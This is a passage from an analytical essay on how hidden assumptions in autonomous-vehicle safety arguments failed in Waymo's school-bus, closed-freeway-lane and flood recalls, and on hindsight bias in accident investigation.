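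The inferred assumption is that engineers could change the predictions without making the older features unsafe. This resembles assumption E, except that the untested part was the combination of new predictions and old rules. Waymo's monitoring of cars in service detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. No car hit anyone, but the company received 12 citations.

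Monitoring revealed the problem before anyone was hurt, but the cars kept passing buses for more than seven weeks. The fix also depended on an assumption, again inferred, that it addressed the main reason Waymo's cars passed school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo reported installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

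### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo started offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The following spring, its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times. In Phoenix, they drove past ramp-closure signs, and in the San Francisco Bay Area, they drove between the cones. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. One assumption that can be inferred from this is that a coned-off lane is a good place to avoid another hazard.

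The 13 entries happened on only three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software can all misread the same closure on the same day, so the fleet can go from no incidents to several before its operator reacts. A threshold based on a monthly average would trigger too late.

Waymo paused freeway service in May and changed its software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. It also improved its information about planned closures and made more remote help available to cars that entered one. Waymo began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

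Despite the changes, eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) drew attention to one on 5 November, when three cars entered a closure on Route 101 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were running a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. Most drivers work out that they should stay back, even if they have never seen one. The inferred assumption is that a closed road has fixed markings such as cones or signs, but here a moving patrol car closed the road.

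On 6 November, Waymo also updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November. It called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said that cars had entered the Route 101 closure despite earlier restrictions and corrections (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Before it can return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

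Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November that appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, Rivers reports. The recall for closed lanes had no permanent remedy yet, and the cars were staying off freeways in the meantime. The other recall concerns intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The collision suggests an assumption that whoever is directing traffic stays in view. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

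Waymo responded to floods much as it did to closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. While working on a remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to a letter from NHTSA. Restrictions like these turn a hidden condition into an explicit limit on the ODD. Avoiding floods is harder to enforce than staying off freeways because it depends on knowing which roads are likely to flood.

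### A good average with gaps in it

Waymo, which issued these recalls, reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers. The recalls are compatible with this good safety record, because an average over all driving is a poor measure of safety in rare situations.

Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance, and a driverless fleet has 18. If an undiscovered assumption then causes two more, it accounts for a tenth of the fleet's injury crashes, but the fleet's reduction relative to human drivers only falls from 82% to 80%.

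The closed-lane incidents don't affect the comparison, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in them. But a car driving at speed among construction workers is still dangerous. Freeway driving may also have little effect on the overall figure, since Waymo had offered freeway rides for only a year.

Recalls are not evidence that the cars are worse than human drivers, who also drive into closed lanes and pass school buses illegally. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the 2025 recall. A fair comparison for closed lanes would require data on how often human drivers enter them on the same kinds of road.

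### The problem of hindsight

If a valid safety argument rules out an accident and the accident happens anyway, at least one of the argument's premises was false. An investigator can therefore always name a violated assumption, but naming one doesn't prove that the engineers were careless.

The investigator has some choice about which assumption to name. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. A software engineer might start with the emergency braking that Uber had ruled out. Each account leads to a different assumption and remedy.

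Appicharla warns that people who know how an accident happened overestimate what they would have foreseen. They may also judge a decision by its result, and so mistake luck for good or bad judgment. But Appicharla thinks Leveson emphasizes hindsight bias too much and risks neglecting other biases.

An assumption can also be easy to write down in advance but hard to recognise as important. If one of the 1,000 or more causal factors in the lane-centring STPA later contributed to a crash, it would look obvious in hindsight, but before the crash it was one entry in a long list. Investigations focus on premises that failed, so we can't learn from them how many unwritten premises were true.

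An accident in Santa Monica, California, shows how hard the judgment can be. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The accident closely resembles the braking car's scenario in which a parked van hides a child. One premise may have been that the car's speed was safe for a street where a child might run out. If so, engineers could correct it by making the car slow down near schools at drop-off time. But even a careful driver might not have been able to avoid the child. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations.

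Waymo had described the construction-zone problem to NHTSA by July 2026, so the closed-lane incidents that autumn were recognisable as a warning without hindsight, though Waymo didn't know whether the June update had worked. It could have used a safety performance indicator to count entries into closed lanes, with a threshold low enough to pause freeway service after the first or second. Waymo would have lost some rides over incidents that hurt no one, but it could have discovered that the update was inadequate before California intervened.
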